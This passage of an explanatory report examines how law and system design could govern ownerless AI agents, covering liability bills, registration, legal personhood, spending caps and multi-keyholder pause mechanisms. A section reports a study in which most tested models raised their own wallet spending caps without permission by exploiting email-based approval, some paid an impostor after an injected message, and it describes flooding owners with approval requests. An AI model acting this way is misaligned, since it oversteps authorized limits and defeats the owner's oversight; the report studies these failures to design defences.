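Some states have approached the question through liability. A Texas law that took effect the same day as California's AB 316 focuses on intentional misconduct, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

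The *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill before the Missouri House of Representatives, would bar AI systems from owning property and attribute their assets to the people or organisations responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. The example agent's $250,000 in ether would legally belong to somebody, but it would be no easier to reach. Deployers would also have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect people's property. That seems impossible for a deployer who kept no key, but the bill accepts compliance with a federal risk-management framework as proof of proper oversight. According to BillTrack50, a committee approved what appears to be the same bill by 10 votes to none in February 2026.

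Britain's data protection regulator took a similar position in October, when it was questioning OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent agent tests. Its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents*. The regulator also asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents.

### An identity for every agent, an owner for most

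Dean Ball proposed a different rule in Hyperdimensional in September 2026. Every agent would have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number, and in many cases a link to a human user. An agent with no human behind it could still trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, it would be blacklisted from the legitimate economy and have its assets frozen. Ball would also restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world, for instance by barring them from buying houses or operating bulldozers.

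Ball opposes a full ban because he expects ownerless agents to exist whether or not they are legal. They have to pay for computing, and he thinks those shut out of honest work will turn to crime to pay for it. He compares a ban to the war on drugs, which in his view made the drug trade more harmful.

The comparison with drug prohibition is weaker than it looks, because drug users want the banned product itself, while few customers particularly want an agent without an owner. An owned agent can write the same report or make the same trade. People who deposit money with an agent and fear that its deployer will steal it are an exception, but most of them need only an owner who can't touch the money.

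Ball's prediction also depends on who enforces the ban. An agent needs a machine and a model to commit fraud, as much as it does for honest work. If hosts and model providers refused to serve ownerless agents, those agents would stop running and couldn't turn to crime. The outcome Ball fears is most likely if customers obey the ban but hosts and model providers don't, because an agent could then keep running but couldn't earn money from honest work.

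Suppose that without a ban people would release 100 ownerless agents, and 20 of them would commit crimes. Even if a ban drove every remaining agent into crime, there would be fewer criminal agents as long as fewer than 20 agents remained. But the people most likely to obey a ban are those whose agents would have been honest. If a ban deterred only the makers of the 80 honest agents, the 20 criminal ones would remain. The ban would prevent some of those 20 if they were well-meant agents that went wrong, as the example agent may have been.

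Ball's system has its own enforcement problem, because a blacklist does little if an agent can get a new identifier for free. If the example agent kept all $80,000 that buyers lose in 40 days and put at risk an honest business worth $30,000, fraud would be profitable unless somebody froze the money in time or a new identity cost more than $50,000. Requiring a deposit of that size, forfeited for fraud, would remove the profit. It would also give victims something to claim, and Ball doesn't otherwise explain who would compensate the victims of an agent without an owner. No penalty would deter an agent that mistakenly believed its token was valuable.

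Ball also considers attaching the identifier to the model instead of the individual agent. If enough agents using one model committed crimes, every ownerless agent using that model would go on the blacklist. He expects AI agents to do most AI research, and he hopes this rule would encourage them to align their successors well. But it would punish many agents that had done nothing wrong, and somebody could get a rival's model blacklisted by committing crimes with it.

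A ban on release and Ball's rule are partly compatible, since the ban applies to people and the rule applies to agents that already exist. Hu and Fangting find a similar mix in animal law. The law punishes people who abandon domestic animals, but treatment of the animals themselves varies. Wild mustangs have legal protection, for example, while governments eradicate feral pigs. Legislators could likewise make it an offence to release an agent without a principal, but still let an ownerless agent trade if somebody posted a bond for it. The easier they made it for ownerless agents to trade, the less the ban would deter people from releasing them, because a deployer who avoided detection would know that the agent could still support itself.

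### Evasion, anonymity and open weights

Fraudsters won't register their agents voluntarily, but the rule would still hinder them. They would have to find a host, a model provider and a platform that didn't check for registration, and the missing certificate would be a warning to customers. Because they would need only one supplier of each kind that didn't check, registration would reach careless and curious deployers more reliably than determined criminals.

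Criminals could also hire front men. In Hu and Fangting's fiction, an agent pays people to pass identity checks for it and names a wallet of its own as heir. The register shows a verified human owner, but nobody can arrange a meeting with that person. Making the registered principal liable would deter some front men. Someone with savings would be unwise to take a few hundred dollars to be liable for $80,000 in losses, but someone with nothing to lose might accept. A bond helps too, because the money is available no matter who signed the form.

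Anonymous speech is harder to protect. Ball accepts that his system would require identifiers for human users as well as agents, but he wants people to be able to keep anonymous social media accounts. A user could prove that a human created the account without revealing which human. He would not allow that anonymity to anyone renting large amounts of computing power. For an agent that mainly posts messages, such as the cartoonist Sovra, the registrar could seal the principal's name until a court ordered its release. That would protect a satirist from angry readers, but not from a government that controlled the courts or a thief who broke into the register.

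Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an agent that uses one has no model provider to check its certificate. It still needs a host, and usually a platform and a way to be paid, so the rule would lose only one of its checkpoints. Making the model's developers responsible for every agent built on it would be a much broader measure, and Ball argues that banning open models wouldn't prevent self-sovereign agents. Missouri's bill excludes developers who release a system free under a recognised open-source licence from its definition of "developer". But it defines a "deployer" to include anyone who creates an AI system, so the exemption may not protect them.

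### When the principal dies

A register goes out of date when a principal dies. Hu and Fangting see three possible responses: shutting the agent down, letting it run without an owner, or passing it to somebody else. Their imaginary standard uses inheritance and requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When an official registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons.

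The Ethereum proposal ERC-7878 already covers part of this for ordinary tokens. An owner can record a will and appoint executors, who announce the owner's death and transfer the tokens after a waiting period. Unlike a token, though, an agent keeps trading between its owner's death and the transfer.

Automatic inheritance could also endanger the owner. Heirs have always stood to gain from a death, but a smart contract would pay them without a court asking how the owner died. Someone who controlled a dead owner's keys would instead have an incentive to hide the death and keep collecting the profits.

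None of this would transfer control of the example agent, because nobody has its keys. An heir could take over only the responsibility, and after day 119 the buyers' losses exceed everything the agent owns. Few people would accept that responsibility. Hu and Fangting leave open what happens if every heir refuses.

A register could make certificates expire so that nobody would have to prove a principal had died. If a principal had to renew in person every 90 days, suppliers would begin refusing the agent at most 90 days after the principal died, unless a successor had signed. A fraud that began on the day of the death could still cost the example agent's buyers $180,000. Shorter intervals would limit the damage but cut off more legitimate agents whose principals were ill or forgetful. The deployer could name a company as a reserve principal at launch. Companies also close, though, so victims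 would be safer if the bond stayed in force after the principal's death.

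## Would making the agent itself a legal person close the gap?

An agent's principal can die, disappear or run out of money, and some agents will never have one. Several scholars therefore suggest making the agent itself answerable by giving it legal personality, the capacity to have legal rights and duties. A buyer could then sue the example agent without first finding its deployer.

Legal personality is a bundle of separate powers and duties, and the law can grant some without the others. A company can own property, make contracts and sue, and courts can hold it liable or fine it, but it can't vote or marry. None of this requires anyone to believe that the company has feelings. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that legislators could assemble a different bundle for each kind of AI system. One agent might have to answer lawsuits without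 any right to welfare, and another might make contracts without anyone deciding whether it was conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 because local Māori regard it as an ancestor, and that law doesn't claim the river is conscious.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject personhood for AI altogether. They argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which they think today's AI systems are unlikely to have. That argument doesn't rule out limited legal personality, but they also oppose making AI systems "juristic persons", the legal category that includes companies, and warn of a slippery slope. The history of companies gives this warning some support. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* notes that American corporations' rights have kept growing since an 1886 railroad case. Rights granted to agents under a narrow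 statute could grow in the same way.

The table compares a company and a ship with the example agent, supposing that a law gave the agent limited personality.

| | Company | Ship | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it own property? | Yes | No, it is property | Yes |
| Can it make contracts? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can a victim sue it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who carries out the judgment? | Its directors and staff | Officials who hold the ship | Its program, or a supplier that can reach the money |

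A judge who orders a company to stop doing something can punish directors who disobey. The example agent has no directors.

### The arrested ship

Ships are the usual precedent for suing a thing. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. Officials arrest it, and if no owner defends the case, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues apply this to an AI system that pays its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner's death. A court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software.

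They considered the simpler rule of requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian, but concluded that it fails when the owner dies or hides. An owner may also avoid liability by arguing that the agent's decision was unforeseeable. They would therefore keep a default legal status ready for agents whose owners nobody can find.

The comparison with ships has limits. A ship eventually has to enter a port, it has resale value, and its owner will often put up security to get it back. The example agent's program is already public, so seizing a copy gains the buyers nothing. The machine belongs to the host, and switching it off would leave the wallet locked. No owner would pay for the agent's release. Only the stablecoin resembles a ship in port, because its issuer can freeze it.

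### A company with no members

Existing law may already let an agent become something close to a legal person. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an argument by the law professor Shawn Bayern that anyone can put software in charge of an American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a business form whose owners, called members, aren't normally liable for its debts. The founder signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the software decides, transfers the software and some money to the company, and resigns as its only member. The company keeps its legal powers, which the software now exercises.

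The last step is contested because, under the model statute that many states have followed, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, but a court might disagree. ERC-8181, the proposal for a token that is held in its own wallet, removes the human owner in much the same way, though only on a blockchain.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki calls companies like this "algorithmic entities" and considers them dangerous. LoPucki expects them to have their greatest advantage over human competitors in crime, because software can't go to prison. A company's name would also hide that no human was in charge, because American states generally don't know who controls the companies they register. If one state cracked down, the company could register in another, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason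 to be strict.

Suppose the example agent's deployer had set up such a company to own the wallet and then resigned. The buyers could sue the company at its registered address and could win by default if nobody answered the lawsuit. The agent could use the company's name to sign leases and perhaps open a bank account, which would make it more useful to honest customers but also more convincing to victims. If the company later failed to pay its annual fee, the state might dissolve it, but the program would keep selling tokens.

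### Would property give an agent something to lose?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that giving AI legal rights would make humans safer. In a 2024 paper they model humans and a powerful AI with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A promise of peace isn't credible, because either side could gain by breaking it. But if the AI can own property, make contracts and sue over broken ones, the two sides can make many small deals. An attack would then forfeit the profits from all later deals.

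Leibo and colleagues conclude from this work that an AI system that owns property can be deterred by the threat of losing it, as people and companies are, while one without property has nothing to lose.

How strongly this deters fraud depends on how much the agent could gain and lose. Suppose the example agent can make $80,000 from fraud, but would lose that and its own $250,000 if a court seized its money. Fraud becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of seizure exceeds 80/330, or about 24 per cent. If the agent had only $10,000 of its own to lose, the chance would have to exceed about 89 per cent.

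The example agent already has $250,000 that nobody can easily take, and giving it a legal right to the money would not make the money easier to seize. Salib and Goldstein's argument applies much better to a capable AI that plans far ahead and seeks human cooperation than to a crude program that sells tokens.

Legal rights might still give an agent a reason to obey, because a court could withdraw them if the agent ignored a judgment. With rights, the agent could sue a host who took the rent and switched off the machine, or recover money from a thief who broke the enclave. Leibo and colleagues compare losing these rights to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender and anyone could then punish them. They suggest that the law might let others seize an outlawed agent's assets without liability.

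For the example agent, that would give the host, who is tempted to steal the wallet, a lawful reward for recovering it. If on day 40 a court offered a fifth of the agent's $246,000 to whoever recovered it, the finder would get $49,200 and the remaining $196,800 would cover the buyers' losses more than twice over. But the offer would also encourage people to break enclaves that protect other customers' secrets, and give them a motive to have honest agents outlawed.

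### What a judgment against the agent would be worth

Qu and colleagues propose giving self-sovereign agents a limited-purpose legal personality. Victims could sue an agent, and courts could fine it or order it to stop, but it would gain no human-like rights. Its obligations would attach to its assets, so authorities could freeze or seize its money.

On day 40 the example agent has more than three times what it owes. If it has paid its bills from the stablecoin, it has $196,000 of that left. With a judgment for $80,000, the buyers could ask a court to order the issuer to freeze that amount and issue replacement tokens to them, which would repay them in full. If all the agent's money were in ether, the same judgment might get them nothing, because the agent would still have the only key and could ignore both the judgment and an additional $100,000 fine.

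How much personality helps the buyers depends on collection. On the earlier invented odds, suing the deployer for the $80,000 gave them an expected $4,000. An agent with legal personality doesn't have to be found, so if the chance of winning stays at 50 per cent, they can expect $40,000 multiplied by the chance of collecting. Suing the agent instead of the deployer is better only if that chance is above 10 per cent. (The law would also have to define fraud by a program that may have no intentions, or make the agent liable without fault.)

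Hu and Rong give four reasons why existing law has difficulty with decentralised agents, and the agents' lack of legal personality is only one of them. Making an agent a legal person would not help with the other three, which are national borders, technology that resists outside control, and deployers who can't stop what they launched.

Legal personality would still be useful in some cases, because it would let buyers sue the agent themselves. Civil forfeiture can reach the same stablecoin without making the agent a person, but the government brings that case. Personality could also bring in bankruptcy rules for dividing the money when there isn't enough for everyone. On day 365 the agent would have $213,500 to set against losses of $730,000. If a trustee could reach all of it, each buyer would recover about 29 cents on the dollar, instead of the first to sue taking everything.

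### A shield for the people behind the agent

The main objection to legal personhood is that an agent's makers would use it to avoid responsibility. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) reported the worry that people might use electronic agents as "liability shields". Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that the builders of a program with legal personality might be able to argue that they weren't responsible for what it did.

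According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has examined the economics of legal personhood for AI, treating it as a grant of limited liability. Zucca lists three features that distinguish AI entities from ordinary firms, including their low cost and their reliance on shared models.

Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can divide a business among many of them. Suppose an owner has 25 agents with $10,000 each instead of one with $250,000. If one agent costs its customers $80,000, they can recover only its $10,000, and the owner keeps the other 24 agents. Requiring a minimum amount of capital for each agent doesn't help much, because the owner can give each one only the minimum.

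Shared models make the harm hard to insure. An insurer might cover 1,000 agents, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of causing an $80,000 loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $1.6 million, and will rarely see more than 30. If they all come from one defect in a shared model, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $80 million in the year the defect appears. Zucca concludes that the incentives of the model's developer then matter most, yet current law makes developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

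Qu and colleagues answer the objection by keeping other people liable. The agent's assets would be an extra source of money, and those who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment would still owe the rest. On day 365, the buyers could take the agent's $213,500 and pursue the deployer for the remaining $516,500. Ordinary company law already holds people liable for fraud they commit themselves, even if they act through a company. A statute would need to preserve that rule for deployers and specify whether it covers those who were careless before launch.

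Under Roman law, slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version in which agents must have registered capital or insurance. But the peculium also protected the owner from larger claims, so the digital version works only if the fund is large enough to cover the harm the agent could do.

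A sanctioned agent might also escape the penalty by cloning itself under a new name, which Leibo and colleagues compare to a "phoenix company" that leaves its debts behind. They propose tying a new agent's reputation to its creator's and requiring identities that nobody can transfer. The example agent can't copy itself, but its deployer could launch another one.

### States that have ruled it out

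Several American states have rejected personality for AI before anyone seriously tried to grant it:

- **Idaho, Utah and North Dakota** have passed measures against recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN.
- **Tennessee** followed in April 2026. The law firm Orrick dates the law to 23 April. FastDemocracy records large majorities in both chambers for a text under which "person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine.
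- **Oklahoma's** House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, as LexBlog reports. SAN quotes its sponsor's remark to the Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Legilist's *HB 3546* shows no action after 21 April 2026 and does not list it as law.
- **Ohio's** bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists none since. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported on 9 November that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.
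- **Missouri's** AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act appears to have got no further than a committee's approval in February 2026.
- **Kentucky** may be next. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

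A definition like Tennessee's doesn't obviously prevent Bayern's arrangement, because it excludes software but still counts a company as a person, even if software makes all the company's decisions. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's bill would go further by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also make the user or owner responsible for harm the system causes, and assign the system's assets to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the aim as outlawing the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it".

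The bill also addresses the kind of splitting Zucca describes. A parent company could be liable if it deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to pay damages, or used layers of companies to deflect blame. The victim would have to prove this, and an owner could argue that $10,000 was a reasonable amount for a small agent.

Ohio's bill, like Missouri's, would give the example agent's money a human owner, probably the deployer. A buyer who won a judgment against the deployer could then claim the stablecoin as the deployer's property, without treating the agent as a person. The buyer would still have to identify the deployer.

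## Can an agent resist arbitrary interference and still be stopped for cause?

The example agent could keep selling its token while a lawsuit against it was pending. Its maker could have prevented this by building in a limited way to stop it. The control has to let people halt the agent for a good reason, such as fraud, without letting any one of them halt it on a whim or take its money.

### Limits that work by themselves

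A spending cap works without anyone watching the agent. If the money sits in a smart contract instead of an ordinary account, the contract can reject any payment that would take the day's total above a set amount. A rate limit restricts the number of payments in the same way. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets developers set both on its wallets for agents, according to DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*.

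Spending caps are most useful against losses that happen too fast for an off switch to prevent. The agent AIxbt sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether, and a cap of $500 a day would have limited that day's loss to $500. But a cap on outgoing payments doesn't protect the example agent's buyers, who lose $2,000 a day by paying the agent.

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard that holds a customer's payment to an agent in a smart contract until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. An honest evaluator would have refused to release the buyers' money for a worthless token. But the standard governs only agents that use it, and the example agent's maker could have ignored it.

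An automatic circuit breaker stops payments when it detects an event its author listed in advance, much as stock exchanges suspend trading after a steep fall. For example, the wallet contract might lock for a day after ten payments to unfamiliar addresses within an hour. That might stop a thief who was emptying the wallet, but not the token fraud, in which nothing unusual leaves the wallet. A rival who knew the rule could also lock the wallet by tricking the agent into making ten small payments.

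The maker can also set a fixed end date, after which the contract stops making ordinary payments and sends the remaining money to somebody named at launch. The contract should use the blockchain's record of the time, because a host could give the agent's program a false date. If the fraud began on the first day, an end date no later than day 119 would leave enough in the wallet to repay every buyer, provided the contract sent the money to them. That end date would also shut down an honest agent after four months, too soon for somebody who wants to invest for a year.

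### Controls that people operate

With timed return, the maker regains control after a set period, which TEE_HEE_HE's makers set at seven days. Until then, depositors needn't trust the maker, but the maker can't help anyone. A week's wait would cost the example agent's buyers $14,000. After the week, the maker could steal the deposits unless it regained only the power to halt the agent.

Permission can also lapse unless somebody renews it, for instance every 30 days, like an expiring registration certificate or a token in Aylward's AIGA draft. An agent whose owner has died then stops by itself. But if only one person can renew the permission, that person can shut down an honest agent by doing nothing. Waiting for permission to lapse is also a slow way to stop an agent. If that person decided the day after a renewal not to renew again, the buyers could lose almost $60,000 more before the agent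 stopped.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill on agents that shop for consumers, defines the agents it covers as acting in a "limited and revocable manner", according to Fortune (2026).

In the remaining design, the agent pauses only if several independent keyholders agree. This resembles renewal, except that the agent keeps running if nobody acts.

### A cap and seven keyholders

Suppose the example agent had launched with both a cap and a pause. Its wallet contract pays out at most $500 a day, which easily covers its $100 of costs. Seven people each have a key, and any four can pause the agent for seven days. To extend the pause, four must sign again. During a pause the contract pays nobody. The agent's program checks the blockchain every minute and stops posting and selling if it finds a pause or if the host has cut off its access to the blockchain. The keyholders can't spend the money,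 raise the cap or change the program.

With the cap, a thief who broke the enclave could take $500 a day instead of $250,000 at once. If the keyholders noticed within five days, the thief would get at most $2,500. Spending $1,000 on equipment would then pay off on average only if the chance of success was above 40 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent without the cap. The thief could also run an altered program that ignored the pause and kept advertising, but the contract would still block its payments.

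A dishonest maker who had none of the seven keys would have to hide a back door in the program before launch. If the program secretly paid the maker $400 a day, it would stay under the cap and the maker would get $146,000 in a year. Depositors could look for this in the published code, but it would be much harder to discover that four of the seven keyholders were the maker's friends, or the maker under different names. With four keys, the maker couldn't take the deposits but could keep them locked until somebody paid a ransom.

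Pausing the agent takes signatures from four of the seven keyholders, and a court could order them to sign. No keyholder can pause the agent alone, but each can sign, so a judge can jail or fine one who refuses. If the keyholders all lived in different countries, no court could force a pause by itself. That would protect a lawful agent from a hostile government but delay help for fraud victims.

A pause wouldn't repay the victims either. If the keyholders paused the agent on day 5, the buyers would have lost $10,000 and the agent would have $249,500 that nobody could pay out. The court would still need the stablecoin's issuer to freeze and replace some of the tokens.

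If any k of n keyholders can pause an agent, an attacker must coerce or bribe k of them to cause a wrongful pause. A justified pause becomes impossible when n − k + 1 of them are absent or unwilling. If four of seven keyholders are needed, both numbers are four. In the table, each keyholder has an assumed 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to pause the agent wrongly and an assumed 20 per cent chance of being unavailable when a pause is needed, independently of the others.

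| Signatures needed | Chance of a wrongful pause | Chance that a justified pause fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 of 7 | 15% | 0.04% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 6 of 7 | Under 0.001% | 42% |

Requiring signatures from four of seven keyholders to pause an agent makes both wrongful pauses and blocked justified pauses less likely than relying on a single keyholder. Requiring six signatures almost rules out a wrongful pause, but a justified one then becomes impossible if two keyholders are away.

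### What happened to real groups of keyholders

The figures in the table hold only if the keyholders are independent. Ronin, a blockchain built for a video game, required five of nine keys to approve withdrawals from its bridge to Ethereum. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the nine keys and still had access to a fifth that it no longer needed. In March 2022 hackers broke into the company's systems, obtained all five and took more than $600 million. The example agent's keyholders can't move money, but if one company had access to enough of their keys, a wrongful pause would be just as easy.

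Arbitrum's Security Council, which froze $71 million in stolen ether within days of the theft, is a more encouraging example of shared control. It is only one success, though, and the keyholders of a $250,000 agent would have less reason to respond to an emergency at night. Paying each of them $1,000 a year would add about $19 to the agent's daily costs of $100, and might not make them much more attentive.

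### Agents that raised their own limits

A spending cap is useless if the agent can change it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models with a real wallet service from Circle, in which raising the cap is supposed to require the owner's approval. The approval process relied on the owner's email, which the agents could access. Each model attempted each of three tasks 20 times.

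In one task the agent had to pay invoices that totalled more than its cap. Nine of the ten models raised the cap in at least one run, although nobody had suggested it. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried, and paid what it could and reported the remaining invoices. When the researchers added a message from an outsider encouraging the agent to raise the cap, the number of models that did so fell to seven, because some recognised the message as an attack and became more careful. In the last task the agent only had to summarise the owner's email, but five models raised the cap and paid an impostor.

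More capable models weren't consistently better behaved. Raising the cap once in 20 attempts is very different from raising it every time. The sums were also only a few cents, and models might be more careful with larger amounts. But an owner who had watched an agent respect its cap for weeks would have had little warning that it might not respect it the next day. After the researchers reported their results, Circle began warning customers not to give an agent access to the email account used for approvals.

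The tests support Allen and colleagues' argument that safeguards inside the model will become inadequate as agents gain more access, and that the systems around the model need their own defences. In the seven-keyholder design, the wallet contract sets a cap that nobody can raise, so even if an argument or hidden instruction persuaded the model, it would not change what the contract allowed.

Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that some approval procedures can't be made secure. If every message between a person and a service passes through a machine that the agent controls, and the person starts with no secret, the agent can read whatever the person reads and send whatever the person would send, so the service can't tell the agent from the person.

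A separate trusted device is necessary, but it must meet two conditions. First, it must either show the person something the agent can't read or receive something from the person that the agent can't forge. Second, its connection to the service must be similarly protected in at least one direction, which in practice means the service needs evidence that the device itself created its key. Breckenridge and colleagues find that authenticator apps and hardware wallets, as people commonly use them, don't meet these conditions. Their prototype, Countersign, meets them with an ordinary phone, on which the owner approves an action by pressing a button or using biometrics.

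The seven keyholders would need devices like this too, especially if they used AI agents to manage their own email and computers. Otherwise an agent that got into four keyholders' computers could fake a pause, or end one early if the design allowed that.

A keyholder with a secure device can still sign without paying attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined ten systems for running agents. Of the seven where this could be measured, none limited an agent's ability to flood its owner with approval requests during a run. The paper proposes a stronger approval method, but flooding still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time in simulations. It also points out that approval can't prevent anything the agent already has permission to do. A pause is less vulnerable to flooding, because the agent gains nothing if a tired keyholder signs one. But after enough false alarms, the keyholders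 might ignore a real one.

### Laws that require a way to stop

EU law already requires a stop mechanism in some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act applies to people who sell applications that use smart contracts to carry out data-sharing agreements, or who deploy such contracts for others. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these sellers and deployers must provide for safe termination or interruption, control access, archive the data and code, and make sure the smart contract matches the data-sharing agreement. The example agent sells a token and has no data-sharing agreement, so the article doesn't cover it.

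Article 36 may be deleted. The European Commission proposed deleting it in November 2025, partly because the stop mechanism it requires might be incompatible with blockchains whose records nobody can alter. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, would also delete it. A week later Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, proposed keeping it, arguing in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) that automated agreements should remain controllable. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but Parliament had not yet settled its own, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 36 was therefore still law at that point.

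The Commission overstates the conflict with blockchains. A developer can write a pause into a smart contract before deploying it, and the blockchain will then enforce the pause as reliably as the rest of the code. The requirement conflicts only with contracts whose developers left out any way to stop them. The Commission's complaint that the article leaves key terms undefined is stronger, since developers can't easily tell what would count as compliance.

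Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a broader rule, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not selling memecoins. An irrevocable agent that assessed loan applicants would plainly have trouble complying. A pause that needs four signatures might not be enough either, since many applicants could be wrongly rejected while the keyholders conferred.

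These duties don't apply yet. datenrecht.ch reports that the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Who would agree to hold a key?

A common objection to a pause key is that it makes its holder a target. Nobody can force the example agent's original deployer to stop it, but criminals, rivals and governments could threaten a keyholder. Keeping the keyholders' names secret would make them harder to threaten, but it would also prevent courts from finding them and depositors from checking that they were independent. A registrar could hold the names under seal, but depositors would then have to trust the registrar.

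Limiting what the keys can do protects the agent more dependably. A kidnapper who controlled four keyholders could pause the agent but not take its money. The cap also makes it harder to bribe keyholders to ignore a fraud. If the buyers' money goes into the capped wallet, a dishonest maker can take at most $400 a day after the agent's costs, or $16,000 over 40 days. If the maker split all of that equally among four keyholders, each would get $4,000 and the maker would have nothing left.

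Keyholders may also worry about lawsuits. The agent's customers could sue if a mistaken pause ruined a trade, and the buyers could sue if the keyholders ignored convincing evidence of fraud. Seven people who share control of a business might even look like partners in it. Few people would accept these risks for $1,000 a year. Legislators could protect keyholders who follow published rules in good faith, while leaving them liable if they take bribes or ignore a court order. A maker can't avoid the problem just by having no keyholders, since the Dutch court that convicted Alexey Pertsev counted the missing safeguard against him.

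### Who gets to set the rules?

Hu and Rong argue that when nobody can obey an order to stop an agent, people have to build limits into the systems it uses. They compare such limits to the barrier down the middle of a road, which works whether or not a driver knows the law. But elected governments normally authorise road barriers, whereas a developer might choose an agent's cap and keyholders without asking anybody. They therefore set four conditions for built-in controls:

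- **Legitimacy:** the people who set the rules need some accepted authority to do so. Votes by token holders are a poor source of it, because the richest holders dominate, few people vote, and everyone without a token is left out.
- **Contestability:** people must be able to challenge the rules and change them, for example through upgrades or sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date.
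- **Transparency:** publishing the code isn't enough. People also need a readable account of what the rules do and what trade-offs they involve.
- **Non-domination:** no person or group should be able to use the controls to exercise arbitrary power over others.

The seven-keyholder design does best on non-domination, because no individual can pause the agent and even all seven together can't spend its money. It does worst on legitimacy if the maker picks the seven. The depositors at least chose to use the agent, but the people who later buy its token have no say. A consumer organisation or a court could appoint some of the keyholders on the buyers' behalf.

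The conditions can also conflict. Publishing the keyholders' names makes the design more transparent but exposes them to threats. Depositors have to worry about who can revise the $500 daily cap, but if nobody can, the agent may be unable to pay its bills when prices rise. One compromise is to let five keyholders propose a higher cap that takes effect after 30 days, so that depositors who object can withdraw their money first. The contract would have to exempt those withdrawals from the daily cap, because at $500 a day depositors could withdraw only $15,000 in that time.

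Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents could move to blockchains with looser rules, and that the people who write the rules could become too powerful. They expect the few companies and developers who build the underlying systems to be easier to reach than thousands of anonymous deployers. That is probably right, but a maker who wants no controls can still put the money in an ordinary blockchain account, which has no cap and no pause. Depositors could refuse to use such an agent, but buyers of its token probably wouldn't check whether it had these controls. Protecting those buyers would depend on hosts, model providers and platforms refusing to deal with agents that can't be paused.
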